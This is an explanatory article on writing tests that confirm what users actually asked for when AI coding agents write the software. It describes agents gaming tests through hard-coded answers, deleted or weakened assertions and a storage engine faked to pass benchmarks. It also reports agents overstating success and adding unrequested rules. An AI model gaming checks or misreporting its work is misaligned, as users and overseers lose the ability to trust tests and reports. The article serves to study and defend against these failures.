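# Designing tests that check what was asked for in AI-generated software

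## How a program can pass its tests without doing what was asked

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing what it does with what it should do. Programmers automated most of this work long ago, so a test is usually a short piece of code that runs the program, checks the result and reports a pass or a fail. For most of the field's history, the people who relied on the tests could also read the program, which gave them a second safeguard. Coding agents have weakened that safeguard. These are AI systems, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, that write, run and change code over many steps with little human help. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 working sessions from open-source developers and found that in 41 percent of the sessions, the agent wrote more than 99 percent of the code that went into the project.

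*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes how, when there is too much code for people to read, their oversight "collapses onto a single surface", the tests. Anyone who relies on the tests needs to know how a program can pass all of them without doing what was asked.

### How a coding agent works

A coding agent is built around a language model, which only produces text. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how the software around the model turns that text into actions. The software sends the model the user's request, and the model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command on the computer. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model replies without requesting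 a tool, for example with a note that it has added the file the user wanted. The work then counts as finished, although nothing in this basic loop checks the final message against the actual state of the program.

Tests fill that gap. In Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the example is a user who types "fix the failing tests". The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, reads them, edits them and runs the tests again. Anthropic's *Best practices* recommends giving the agent a check of this sort for every task, because without one the only signal for stopping is that the work looks done. Users can even make the check a gate: a script runs the tests whenever the agent tries to stop, and sends it back to work if they fail. (After eight refusals in a row, Claude Code lets the agent stop anyway.)

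The advice is good, and *TinyMonOS* (Monperrus, 2026) shows how much an agent can build by following it. Monperrus gave one agent a goal and an empty folder and wrote no code. The agent produced a small operating system and the compiler that translates its source code into machine instructions. While building them, it ran its scripted checks 125 times and failed them 23 times. But a defect that one check could not detect stayed in the system until another check exposed it.

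Developers also use test results to train models. The Qwen Team, which develops the Qwen language models, builds training tasks from real repairs to public software (*The Verification Horizon*, 2026). For each task, it assembles tests that fail on the broken version and pass on the repaired one. The model's reward, the score that training pushes it to raise, depends on whether its code passes these tests. Researchers who study how well agents do use test results too. In its economic research, Anthropic counts passing tests as evidence that a coding session accomplished what the person set out to do.

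The software engineer Doug Turnbull thinks that tests are becoming the real source code, and that when an agent fails, it is because somebody left out a test. This is a useful way for test writers to think, but it assumes that people can list their requirements in advance. The Qwen Team doubts that they can, and says people often cannot describe what they expect until they see a counterexample.

### The parts of a test

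Suppose the owner of a small hotel asks a coding agent for a booking site. Somewhere in it, a function (a named piece of code that takes an input and returns a result) has to decide whether a year is a leap year. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, use the same function to explain testing. A six-line test of it, in the programming language Python, could look like this:

```python
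def test_leap_years():
    expected = {2024: True, 2023: False,
                1900: False, 2000: True}
    for year, answer in expected.items():
        result = is_leap_year(year)
        assert result == answer
```

The test runs the function on each of four years and compares the results with the listed answers. The last line is the **assertion**, which states what must be true and makes the test fail if it is not. The **oracle** is whatever supplies the right answer, here the four listed answers. A collection of such tests is a **test suite**.

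How far an oracle can be trusted depends on where it came from. Mughal and Bilal point out that two assertions can look identical while one encodes a written requirement and the other a language model's guess. An agent that writes its own tests may also run the program and record its output as the expected value. Such a test will fail if the output later changes, but it will pass if the output was wrong from the start.

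The values above come from the calendar rule that a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. If the owner or a programmer writes that rule down, it is part of the **specification**, the written statement of what the program must do. The owner's **intent** also includes requirements that the owner never wrote down but would have mentioned if asked, such as that guests can book the night of 29 February 2028 and that the site does not crash when somebody types "next year" into the year box. The intent covers the whole experience of booking a room, the specification covers only the leap-year rule for every year, and the test checks only four years.

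A function that follows the rule needs two lines. The sign `%` gives the remainder after division, and `!=` means "is not equal to".

```python
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

### Kinds of workaround

A **workaround** is code that makes a test pass without doing what the test exists to confirm, whether or not the agent chose this deliberately. The crudest kind is **hard-coding**, which means writing the expected answers into the program instead of computing them:

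```python
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year in (2024, 2000)
```

This passes the test but is wrong about 2028. Long programs can have the same problem. Zhao and colleagues found that an agent had written a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of memorized test inputs. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) measured how often agents do this when it is easy. They gave agents 154 hard programming puzzles, with most of the tests in a file that the agent could open and edit. On the 145 puzzles with fair tests, Claude Code hard-coded answers in 2.1 percent of cases and Codex in 0.7 percent, both running 2025 models. On the other nine, whose faulty tests rejected some correct answers or broke the puzzle's own rules, the rates were 33 and 44 percent. Nine puzzles is a tiny sample, but higher rates make sense there because copying the answer may be the only way to pass a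 test that contradicts the request.

Other programs do compute something, by a rule of thumb that happens to fit the tested cases:

```python
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year % 8 == 0
```

All four assertions pass, because 8 divides 2024 and 2000 and does not divide 2023 or 1900. The function misses about half of all leap years, including 2028. Gabor and colleagues found this kind of program in 20.7 percent of Claude Code's answers to the fair puzzles, about ten times its rate of hard-coding. A typical one computed correct answers for small inputs and returned a fixed answer, such as 0, for all large ones. They did not count these programs as outright gaming, because a rule of thumb can also be an agent's best effort at a problem it cannot solve.

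A component may be present in name only:

```python
def send_confirmation(guest):
    return "Confirmation sent"
```

If the test checks only the message on the screen, the program passes even though no guest ever receives an email. A program can also include a complete component that it never uses, such as a library of reusable parts that is missing from the finished pages. The task in *Building to the Test* (2026) allows this outcome.

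Sometimes every feature works when a test tries it alone, and the features fail together:

```python
def add_booking(room): bookings.append(room)
def is_free(room): return room not in reservations
```

Suppose a booking site has one function that books a room and another that checks whether a room is free. The first function's test books a room and finds it in the list `bookings`. The second function's test puts a room into the list `reservations` and confirms that the room is no longer free. Both tests pass, but the functions use different lists, so a guest can book room 12 and the site will go on offering it. Zhao and colleagues saw agents build larger systems whose features each passed their own tests but shared no data with one another.

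Finally, the agent can leave the program alone and change the test:

```python
# before:  assert result == answer
assert result in (True, False)
```

The new assertion accepts either yes or no, even when the answer is wrong. Deleting the test has the same effect and is harder to notice. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding agent, lists weakening existing tests and writing new ones whose assertions cannot fail among its suspect behaviours.

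The Qwen Team's figures give a rough idea of how common some of these behaviours are during training. An automated review of one model's attempts flagged 3.7 percent for tampering with tests and 30 percent for overfitting, or fitting the code too closely to the tests the agent can see while it works. The review looked for behaviour that can lead to an undeserved pass, so a flag does not prove that a pass was undeserved. Attempts flagged for overfitting solved the task less often than average, at 52 percent compared with 60 percent for all attempts.

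### Bugs, unfinished work and motive

An ordinary bug is a mistake in a real attempt at the work. In Monperrus's experiment, for example, the agent left out the compiler's handling of `\b`, the code for the backspace character, so the compiler read it as the plain letter b. In the finished system, every b that a user typed into a command deleted the character before it. No part of the system reported an error, as was the case for 45 of the 113 defects Monperrus counted. A test exposed the bug by typing "build" and comparing the echo on the screen with the expected text.

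A silent bug and a workaround can look alike from the outside, because in both cases the tests pass and the program is wrong. A bug's errors fall wherever the attempt went wrong, which may well be somewhere a test covers, whereas a workaround is right in the tested cases and unreliable everywhere else because the tests shaped it. Repeated revision against the same tests favours such code, so a few extra test cases chosen in the same style will often miss it.

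Openly unfinished work is a separate case because it does not mislead the owner. If the leap-year function stops with an error for century years, or the agent reports that it has not handled them, the hotel owner knows what is missing and can decide what to do. This is true even though the program may contain only as much working code as one with a workaround.

Whether the agent meant to cheat is harder to determine, and a test designer doesn't need to settle it. *Why do models task game* describes experiments on the motives behind such behaviour. DeepSeek v4 Pro's likelihood of gaming a task depended on what it believed about oversight, the grader's ability and credit for partial success. These findings matter a good deal to people who train models, but they don't change what the test has to do. If a function is wrong about 2028, its test needs to include a year like 2028, whatever caused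 the error.

*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) similarly classifies agents' conduct by the act, so an agent that narrows an assertion has broken the rule even if its program turns out to be correct. That convention suits a rule about conduct, but some of the cases it counts are programs that work. A test designer needs to distinguish whether the agent touched the tests from whether the program does the job.

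### How often agents overstate success

A user who does not read the code also depends on the agent's own account of it. The best evidence on how far to trust that account comes from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which Selena Zhang and colleagues at Transluce, an AI research organization, published in August 2026. The paper examines about 8,600 real sessions, somewhat more than half from the SWE-chat collection and the rest from Transluce's own work.

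The study looked for overselling, which it defines as messages from an agent that would lead a reasonable user to think the work more complete, or better checked, than the evidence in the session supports. A reviewer model, meaning an AI model that judges code or the record of how an agent wrote it, read each session. It collected the agent's claims and looked for matching evidence in the commands the agent had run and their output. A claim counted as overselling, whether or not the agent was deliberately lying, if the evidence contradicted it or if the agent reported something as working that it had never tried. A caveat excused the agent only if it named the specific gap.

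Under the instructions, the label "severe" applied only to conduct that was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as deploying unchecked code to production. To remove false alarms, a second model then generated an argument against the label for every session marked "severe".

| Sessions | Number judged | Any overselling | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
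| Transluce's own | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

The headline figure of about 2 percent therefore describes only the public sessions. Across both sets, the rate of severe cases is close to 1 percent. In one example, an agent was asked to convert a set of tests to a new format. It could not convert one of them, deleted it, and reported "Integration Tests Converted" with a tick. In a milder case, an agent added a missing link to a web page and published the change. The page was behind a login and the agent never saw it, but it still listed the link under "Verified working".

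Several features of the method lower the severe figure. The reviewer model had the session record but not the whole program, and it treated unknown consequences as not severe. Skipped steps were hard to catch because finding one means checking the entire record. Honest misreadings could not count as severe. One rule raises the overall rate, because a false claim counted even if the agent corrected it a few messages later. The sessions also may not be representative. Baumann and colleagues describe their developers as early adopters who agreed to public logging, and about 69 percent of the data comes from Claude Code. With the same reviewer model, the rate of any overselling was six times higher in one set of sessions than in the other, so there is probably no single rate for coding agents.

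A more basic gap is that the study can miss workarounds, because the instructions don't count an accurate report of success as overselling. An agent could hard-code two leap years, run the test and truthfully write that all tests pass. The study measures how well agents' claims match the evidence they had, and a weak test gives weak evidence whether or not the agent is honest.

Test designers need to work out what to check so that doing the work is the easiest way to pass. If a test checks four years that the agent knows in advance, a program that lists the two leap years is shorter than one that applies the leap-year rule, and both pass. If the test checks ten thousand years chosen after the agent has finished, the program that applies the rule is much shorter. More test cases would not expose the confirmation function that sends nothing. To catch that, the test must check whether the confirmation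 reached the guest's mailbox.

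## Turning a request into statements that can be tested

A request for software usually describes a result in general terms, while a test needs a specific situation and an observable outcome. Suppose a clinic wants a page where patients book and pay for appointments, and its manager writes to a coding agent: "Before patients pay, tell them that cancellation is free until 24 hours before the appointment. Take the number of hours from our settings." Staff use a settings screen to change values such as opening times without touching the code.

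### From one request to five requirements

A requirement is a single statement that is either true or false of the finished program. One way to find the requirements in a request is to follow a patient through the page and ask what they see and when they see it, where the number comes from, and what happens if they then cancel.

| Requirement | A way to check it |
|---|---|
| The text is visible | Open the page as a patient and look for the cancellation terms on the screen |
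| It appears before payment | Look for it while the patient can still leave without paying |
| It follows the setting | Change the setting from 24 to 48 and confirm that the page shows 48 |
| Cancelling 25 hours before is free | Cancel at that point and confirm that the clinic charges nothing |
| Cancelling 23 hours before is not free | Cancel at that point and confirm that the clinic charges the fee |

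The two cancellation rules go beyond the manager's wording, which only covers what patients read. But the manager obviously wants the text to be true, and a page could meet every requirement about the text while charging everybody regardless of the terms it showed.

The times of 25 and 23 hours lie just either side of the limit, so a program with a limit of 12 or 48 hours fails at one of them. A program with the number 24 written into its code passes at both, so the test should also try another setting:

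```python
def test_cancellation_fee():
    for limit in (24, 48):
        settings.free_hours = limit
        assert fee(hours_before=limit + 1) == 0
        assert fee(hours_before=limit - 1) > 0
```

`fee` books a trial appointment, cancels it the given number of hours beforehand and returns the charge. Without the second setting, the test could miss a fault where changing the limit on the settings screen updates the text but not the fee. A clinic that changed its limit to 12 hours would then tell patients they could cancel for free 20 hours ahead, but charge them for doing so.

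The agent can choose how to build the page, including the exact wording, function names and layout. Any program that meets all five requirements is acceptable.

### Tests that check too little

A test checks too little when it omits something that everyone involved took for granted. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) reports a case that Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, described at the AI Conference. A coding agent made a database about six times faster and passed its tests, but the database had stopped storing data.

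The database was a key-value store, which saves each value under a name, called the key, and returns it on request. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Stoica's group, describes the system of AI agents that wrote the store and revised it for speed over many rounds. After about 12 rounds without progress, the number of requests the store could handle per second rose about sixfold. This surprised a human reviewer, who read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that answers requests for data. The speed test computed its values from the key and a small starting number, or seed. The agent had used this pattern to write a store that kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value whenever the test requested it. The results matched what the test had written, so the store passed the correctness checks.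 The method would not work for real data such as a customer's address, which cannot be calculated from a key and a seed.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, including Stoica, 2026) uses the case to distinguish two gaps. The **requirement gap** is the difference between the intent and the specification. In this case, nobody had written that the store must keep whatever values its users supply. The **model gap** is the difference between the conditions that the tests assume and those the program meets in use. ("Model" here means a representation of the program's surroundings, not an AI model.) In this case, the tests used predictable values, unlike those the store receives in use.

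Krentsel and colleagues argue that closing one gap does not close the other, since better test data adds nothing to the written requirements. The two gaps are harder to separate in this example. The sample specification in Liu and colleagues' paper already states that a read returns the last value written. Applied to every possible value, that rule forbids the trick, so the predictable data was probably the main reason the trick worked. The distinction is still useful because one gap requires a decision by someone with authority over what the program is for, while the other requires evidence about how people will use it. Liu and colleagues recommend putting hidden randomness into the test values, which addresses the model gap. They also recommend restarting the store and checking that the data survives. That check makes sense only if somebody has decided that the data should survive, which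 is not true of every store.

The team found another omission in the same project much faster because it caused a crash. The specification gave a store a memory budget of 8 gigabytes, and the agent's first working version used all of it while idle, then ran out of memory within the first 30 seconds of the evaluation. The person who wrote the specification had assumed that any reasonable program would leave some memory free. Once the team added a line about headroom, the same agent left about 15 percent free. The missing storage requirement was harder to notice because it had improved the score, and the team found it only because somebody doubted that result.

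The requester can sometimes make a shortcut legitimate by writing down the assumption behind it. One of the agent's stores used each key directly as a position in a table. This worked because the keys in the test data were closely packed whole numbers, but it would have returned wrong results for most other keys. Liu and colleagues recommend scrambling the test keys unless the real ones will also be closely packed whole numbers. In that case, the requester should say so in the specification.

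The booking page has a model gap if its tests never include a night when the clocks change. Twenty-four hours before 9 a.m. on the morning after the change is 8 a.m. or 10 a.m. the day before, but a program that subtracts one calendar day gets 9 a.m.

### Tests that require too much

A test can also reject programs that do what the requester wanted. If the booking-page test looks for the exact words "Free cancellation until 24 hours before your appointment", it fails a page with the words "You can cancel free of charge up to 24 hours before". A test can even contradict the request, for example by requiring a fee for cancelling 25 hours before the appointment. An agent that can see such a test has to report the conflict, leave the test failing or write a workaround.

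Tests that require too much are common even in published collections. Developers have used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repairs to public software, to compare coding models. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6 percent of the set, all problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of the audited problems had tests that reject working solutions, which comes to about 16 percent of the whole set. One task describes a single fault in a mathematics library, but its tests cover three. SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement that OpenAI recommended, has tests that require too little. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an audit of 100 of its problems, in which the most common fault was tests that barely checked the required function.

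If a test checks for something the request didn't include and the agent can't see the test, the agent fails. In ProgramBench, for example, agents have to recreate a program from a little documentation and running the original. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* points out that the hidden tests for one biology tool cover two commands, `hrum` and `kfreq`, that appear nowhere in the material the agent receives.

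*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, October 2025) examines what agents do when they can see an impossible test. It took existing programming tasks and altered the tests so that no program that follows the description could pass. The "one-off" version changed one expected value, so a test might assert that 7 is not a prime number. The "conflicting" version added a copy of an existing assertion with a different answer, so the same input had to give two results. The agents could read and edit the tests, but their instructions forbade editing and told them to stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any pass therefore broke the instructions, and nobody had to judge whether a solution was honest.

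Each version contains 103 puzzles from LiveCodeBench and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues also confirmed that both the original repair and the unrepaired program failed the altered tests.

Two groups repeated the puzzle half with other models in November 2026. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7 percent of the impossible tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 2.8 percent and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7 percent. In *EPISTEME*, Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026) counted 18 workarounds in 197 runs of Qwen3-235B and 31 in 203 runs of Mistral Large 3. The table splits the results by version.

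| Study | Tasks | Model | One-off | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 76% | 54% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Puzzles | GPT-5 | 2.9% | 1% |
| Ghosh | Puzzles | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% |
| Ghosh | Puzzles | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.6% | 0% |
| Ghosh | Puzzles | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Bobadilla and colleagues | Puzzles | Qwen3-235B and Mistral Large 3 together | 21% | 4% |

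An agent can pass a one-off test by adding one special case to the code. Passing conflicting tests takes more ingenuity, unless the agent edits the tests. Zhong and colleagues found one program that returned an object that counted as equal to any text, and another that counted how many times it was called and changed its answer on the second call.

The studies allowed different numbers of attempts and gave different instructions, so small differences between the rows mean little. The newer results cover only the puzzles, so they don't show whether current models do better on real projects, where GPT-5's rates were far higher. Some evidence suggests that the problem lasted into 2026. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model used workarounds in 37.5 percent of cases on a different set of impossible coding problems, or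 20 percent when its instructions warned against them.

An agent's training matters too. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a small OpenAI model in coding environments that rewarded workarounds. Its rate on the impossible puzzles rose from 3 to 38 percent.

Passing an impossible task does not prove that a model acted in bad faith. In one task, the request was to stop using an outdated option name, but the altered test required that name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 followed the test and justified this as support for older programs. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether that was a pretext or a misunderstanding. Outside an experiment, a test that disagrees with the description is sometimes the better guide to what the user wants.

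Whatever the motive, a bad test makes workarounds more likely, which fits the higher rate of hard-coding that Gabor and colleagues saw on faulty puzzles. Stricter instructions can help a great deal. On the conflicting puzzles, GPT-5's rate fell from 92 percent with the loosest wording to 1 percent with the strictest, although a similar change on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks only lowered it from 66 to 54 percent. Letting agents end the task by flagging it for a human worked better there. When Zhong and colleagues added this option, GPT-5's rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and that of o3, another OpenAI model, from 49 to 12. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

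It is better still to find bad tests before the agent encounters them. If a trustworthy version of the program exists, the test writer can run the tests on it, and any test that fails is suspect. Without one, a reviewer has to compare the tests with the request. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) uses three models from different developers for this. It accepts a specification only if all three agree that it tells a competent engineer all the behaviour the hidden tests require, without dictating the program's internals. However, the specification writers had seen the hidden tests, so a specification can match its tests and still miss what a user would want.

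*TestJack* (2026) addresses both kinds of error. One agent looks for faults in a program that has already passed its tests and writes tests that expose them. Another checks each test against the original instruction and decides whether to keep it, which reduces the risk of replacing a lenient test suite with an unfair one.

### Requirements about what must not happen

Most requests describe what a program should do, and much of what people leave out is what it should not do. The clinic's manager is unlikely to write that the page must not charge a card twice or let one patient cancel another's appointment. Liu and colleagues found that agents under pressure to improve speed dropped requests or made up values, and warn that "what is not forbidden the agent will exploit". Agents can also add rules that nobody wanted. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of an agent that decides to ignore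 duplicate refund requests without telling anyone.

A test of a prohibition has to attempt the forbidden act. For example, it could log in as one patient, try to cancel another patient's appointment, and check that the page rejects the request and that the appointment is still in the calendar. The refusal message alone, like the earlier "Confirmation sent" message, doesn't prove what the software did. Test suites that use only valid input never attempt anything forbidden, which is how a C compiler written by coding agents could accept invalid programs.

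Nobody can list every forbidden outcome. It is often easier to state what may change and require everything else to stay the same:

```python
def test_cancelling_changes_nothing_else():
    before = all_appointments()
    cancel(before[0])
    assert all_appointments() == before[1:]
```

The test cancels the first appointment on the list and checks that the rest of the list is unchanged. The same assertion fails if the program deletes a second appointment, moves one to another day or creates a duplicate. It also requires the cancelled appointment to disappear from the list, which is too strict if the clinic wants to keep a record of cancellations there.

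A prohibition also needs a matching positive requirement. A page that never cancels anything passes every test for wrongful cancellation, and only a test that a legitimate cancellation works will reveal the fault. Even a good set of tests for a prohibition shows only that the program blocked the attempts somebody thought of, so for serious harms it is safer to make the act impossible. Lorica advises removing agents' access to a sensitive system instead of telling them to stay out. Similarly, a trial version of the booking page should have no connection to real bank cards.

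### Confirming the requirements with the requester

*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a procedure that uses concrete cases to draw out what people cannot state in advance. The user describes a function in ordinary language. A language model writes several candidate programs and tests, and the system runs every test on every program. It then shows the user one test at a time and asks whether the result is what they want. After each answer, it discards the programs whose results conflict with it. At the end, it returns the approved tests and the programs that pass them.

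One example is a function that should recognize "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". The system asks whether `aa_bb_cc` should count. A user who had only two sequences in mind answers no, which removes every program that accepts it. The system then asks about `aa_bb`, and the user answers yes. The original description didn't say how many sequences were allowed, and the user might not have noticed without seeing the example.

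TiCoder chooses its questions so that either answer removes many programs. If a test passes on *p* of the remaining programs and fails on *f*, its score is the smaller of *p* and *f* divided by the larger. With ten programs, an even split scores 1 and a nine-to-one split scores about 0.11, so TiCoder shows the test with the even split first.

In a study with 15 programmers, those who used TiCoder were more likely to judge correctly whether AI-written code was right, and they reported less mental effort. In a larger trial, the share of tasks on which the first program offered was correct rose by an average of about 46 percentage points within five questions. The researchers took the answers to those questions from a correct reference program instead of a person. People get tired and change their minds, so the gain is closer to an upper limit than to what a clinic manager would get. The researchers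 also warn that the method may fail if the tests are too complicated for the user to judge.

Later work has moved towards asking about the cases that matter most. Krentsel and colleagues cite ClarifyGPT, also from 2024, as evidence that questions asked before an agent writes code reduce bugs. They propose that agents search for cases in which two sensible readings of a requirement lead to different behaviour, and put those to the person in charge. The booking page has several:

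| Case | What the request leaves open | A manager's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| A patient cancels exactly 24 hours before | Whether this is free | Free |
| A patient books 15 hours before the appointment | Whether to show the usual text, although the free period is over | Tell the patient that cancellation is not free |
| The clinic changes the setting from 24 to 48 after a patient has paid | Which limit applies to that patient | The one the patient saw |

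Each answer supplies the expected result for a new test. Krentsel and colleagues suggest that the agent ask for the person's own judgment before showing a recommendation, because people tend to rely too much on automated advice. Lorica proposes that agents list the assumptions they added, the requirements they changed and the ambiguities they did not resolve, and a manager can read this list without knowing how to read code.

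### Unstated wishes, changing requirements and the requester's time

Questions only help with cases that somebody thinks to raise. Nobody asked Stoica's group whether a store should keep what is put into it, and a second AI reading the same documents could easily have missed that question too. A model trained to predict the manager's answers would not solve this, because it could match every past answer and still be wrong about the next case.

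Krentsel and colleagues think a complete specification is possible only for tightly limited tasks. One example is a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. A test can check all 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, but that still leaves out the circuit's speed and power consumption.

Requirements also change during the work. A manager may realize that large refunds need human approval only after an agent has issued the first one. If the clinic decides that a patient's first late cancellation each year is free, the test at 23 hours may contradict the new policy. An agent that still has to pass that test would face a conflict between the test and the requirement, like the agents in ImpossibleBench. The requirement and the test should therefore be updated to match the manager's decision before the agent starts on the code. If nobody is available to decide, Krentsel and colleagues would restrict the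 agent to actions it can undo.

All of this takes the requester's time. Stack Overflow's *The right amount of spec for agentic development* (2026) points out that a short request looks quick, but the requester then spends time on rounds of review and correction, and in effect becomes the oracle. A full formal specification moves that work to the start. TiCoder's five questions were about one short function, and at that rate a booking site with 300 functions would need 1,500. It makes more sense to ask about what patients see and pay, starting with mistakes that the clinic could not easily reverse, such as a wrong charge.

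## Checking source text, page content or what the user sees

A test of a web page can search the program's source code, search the page sent to the browser, or check what the browser displays. Source searches are the quickest to write and the easiest to pass without building the feature. The clinic's booking page, which has to show the cancellation terms before payment and take the number of hours from the settings, illustrates how much a test must check before a workaround takes more effort than the real feature.

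### Five tests for the booking page

The simplest test searches the source code for a name that the finished feature would probably contain:

```python
def test_source_mentions_policy():
    source = open("booking.py").read()
    assert "cancellationPolicy" in source
```

One line passes it:

```python
cancellationPolicy = None
```

This creates a variable, a named place to store a value, that the rest of the program never uses, so patients see no difference. The test also fails good programs that use a different name, such as `refundTerms`. In AI Engineer's *Beyond Code Coverage* (2026), the write-up of a conference talk, Marlene Mhangami of Microsoft and GitHub describes the same problem with a test of discounted orders. If the test depends on the internal function `calculate`, renaming that function makes the test fail even though customers still pay the right price. Mhangami recommends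 testing the final price instead.

The next test searches the page itself. A browser receives a page as HTML, which is text with tags such as `<p>` to mark a paragraph.

```python
def test_page_contains_terms():
    html = requests.get(BOOKING_PAGE).text
    assert "Free cancellation until 24 hours before" in html
```

`requests.get` downloads the page without displaying it, so hidden text is enough:

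```html
<p style="display:none">Free cancellation until 24 hours before</p>
```

A test that searches the HTML source for a paragraph can pass even when the style `display:none` keeps that paragraph off the screen. It can also fail a good page, because many sites send almost empty HTML and build the text in the browser with a script.

To check what a patient sees, the test has to open the page in a real browser:

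```python
def test_patient_sees_terms(page):
    page.goto(BOOKING_PAGE)
    expect(page.get_by_role("button", name="Pay")).to_be_visible()
    expect(page.get_by_text("24 hours before")).to_be_visible()
```

Here `page` is a browser tab under the test's control, and the two `expect` lines are assertions. They pass if the tab shows a Pay button and the cancellation terms. The test never presses the button, so any text it finds is text that a patient can read before paying. The cheapest way to pass is a fixed sentence:

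```html
<p>Free cancellation until 24 hours before your appointment</p>
```

Patients can now read the terms, but the page ignores the clinic's settings. If staff change the limit to 48 hours, it will still show 24. The test therefore has to change the setting:

```python
def test_terms_follow_setting(page):
    hours = random.randint(30, 99)
    set_free_hours(page, hours)
    page.goto(BOOKING_PAGE)
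    expect(page.get_by_text(f"{hours} hours before")).to_be_visible()
```

`set_free_hours` opens the settings screen as a member of staff, types the number and saves it. The number is random because an agent that knew the test would use 48 could add a special case for 48. The easiest way to show an unpredictable number is to read it from the settings, so the text is now likely to be right. But the test never cancels a booking, and this function passes it:

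```python
def cancellation_fee(hours_before):
    return 0
```

Every cancellation is now free, whatever the page says. A function that always charges the fee would pass too. The last test compares the charges with the promise:

```python
def test_charges_match_promise(page):
    set_free_hours(page, 24)
    assert charge_after_cancelling(page, 25) == 0
    assert charge_after_cancelling(page, 23) == LATE_FEE
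```

`charge_after_cancelling` books an appointment in the browser, sets the program's clock to the given number of hours before the appointment, and cancels. It then reads the charge from a trial account with the payment company, because the page could show a refund that never happened. `LATE_FEE` is the clinic's actual fee. An assertion that only required a charge above zero would pass with a charge of one cent.

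The cheapest workaround is now close to the real thing:

```python
def cancellation_fee(hours_before):
    return 0 if hours_before >= 24 else LATE_FEE
```

As in the earlier test of the fee, a second setting exposes the fixed limit. This time the setting is random, and the new lines go at the end of the test:

```python
    hours = random.randint(30, 99)
    set_free_hours(page, hours)
    assert charge_after_cancelling(page, hours + 1) == 0
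    assert charge_after_cancelling(page, hours - 1) == LATE_FEE
```

A program could still recognize the trial patient or the trial payment account and behave correctly only for them. Doing so takes more code than reading the setting, so an agent would have to make a deliberate effort to cheat.

### Observing the result and changing its cause

The hidden text passed the test because the test checked a place that patients never see. The fixed sentence passed because, while the setting stays at 24, it looks the same as a sentence that depends on the setting. To catch both errors, a test should check the result where the user sees it, then change whatever the request says the result depends on and confirm that the result changes accordingly. Here, the test should check the terms on the screen and the charge on the patient's card statement, and vary the setting and the time of the cancellation.

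This small experiment benefits from a control, such as checking that changing the clinic's opening hours does not affect the cancellation limit.

*Building a research-software catalog with a coding agent* describes how Yoshimi, Terasaki and Yamada (2026) built a catalogue of research software with Claude Code at the University of Tokyo. The catalogue's pages showed relative dates, such as "3 days ago". The program calculated these only when it built the site, so they became more wrong each day until the next build. The footer also presented the build time as the time somebody had last updated the data. Both looked plausible, and a test that only checked for a visible date would have passed.

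The team found the problem by checking the running site instead of relying on the code. A test could find it by advancing the clock and rebuilding the site separately. If the test moves the clock forward a week without a rebuild, "3 days ago" should become "10 days ago". If it rebuilds the site without new data, the date in the footer should stay the same.

The catalogue gave each project a readiness score out of 100, including 15 points for having tests. The scoring could wrongly count "-test" in a project's name as evidence of a test suite. Yoshimi and colleagues report that many such errors were hard to spot in the rules but obvious on the finished pages.

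### How browser automation finds visible text

Browser automation tools start a real browser and control it from code. The tests above use Playwright, an open-source tool from Microsoft. The browser downloads the page, runs its scripts and works out the size, position and style of every element on the page. Playwright then searches the finished page, including any text that the scripts added.

Playwright's *Locators* describes several ways to find an element. `get_by_text` finds elements that contain the given words, and treats line breaks and repeated spaces as a single space. `get_by_role` finds a control by its type and name, such as a button called "Pay", much as a screen reader presents it to a blind user. If a click instruction matches two buttons, the test stops with an error.

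Programmers can also attach a test id, a label in the code that users never see. A test that finds the Pay button by its id still passes after somebody renames the button "Book now". It also passes if somebody renames it "Delete", so a test that relies on an id should check the button's text as well.

"Visible" has a technical meaning that is broader than the everyday one. According to Playwright's *Auto-waiting*, an element is visible if it takes up some space on the page and does not have the style `visibility:hidden`. This excludes the hidden paragraph above, but a completely transparent one counts as visible:

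```html
<p style="opacity:0">Free cancellation until 24 hours before</p>
```

Cypress 16, a competing tool, instead treats transparent elements as hidden when a test checks visibility (Cypress, *Interacting with Elements*). Playwright also ignores colour and overlap when it checks visibility, so white text on a white background counts as visible, as does a sentence underneath a cookie banner. It is stricter about clicks, and first waits until the element has stopped moving and checks that nothing covers it. A test that presses the Pay button would therefore fail if a banner covered the button, but a test that only checks whether the cancellation terms are visible would still pass with a banner over them.

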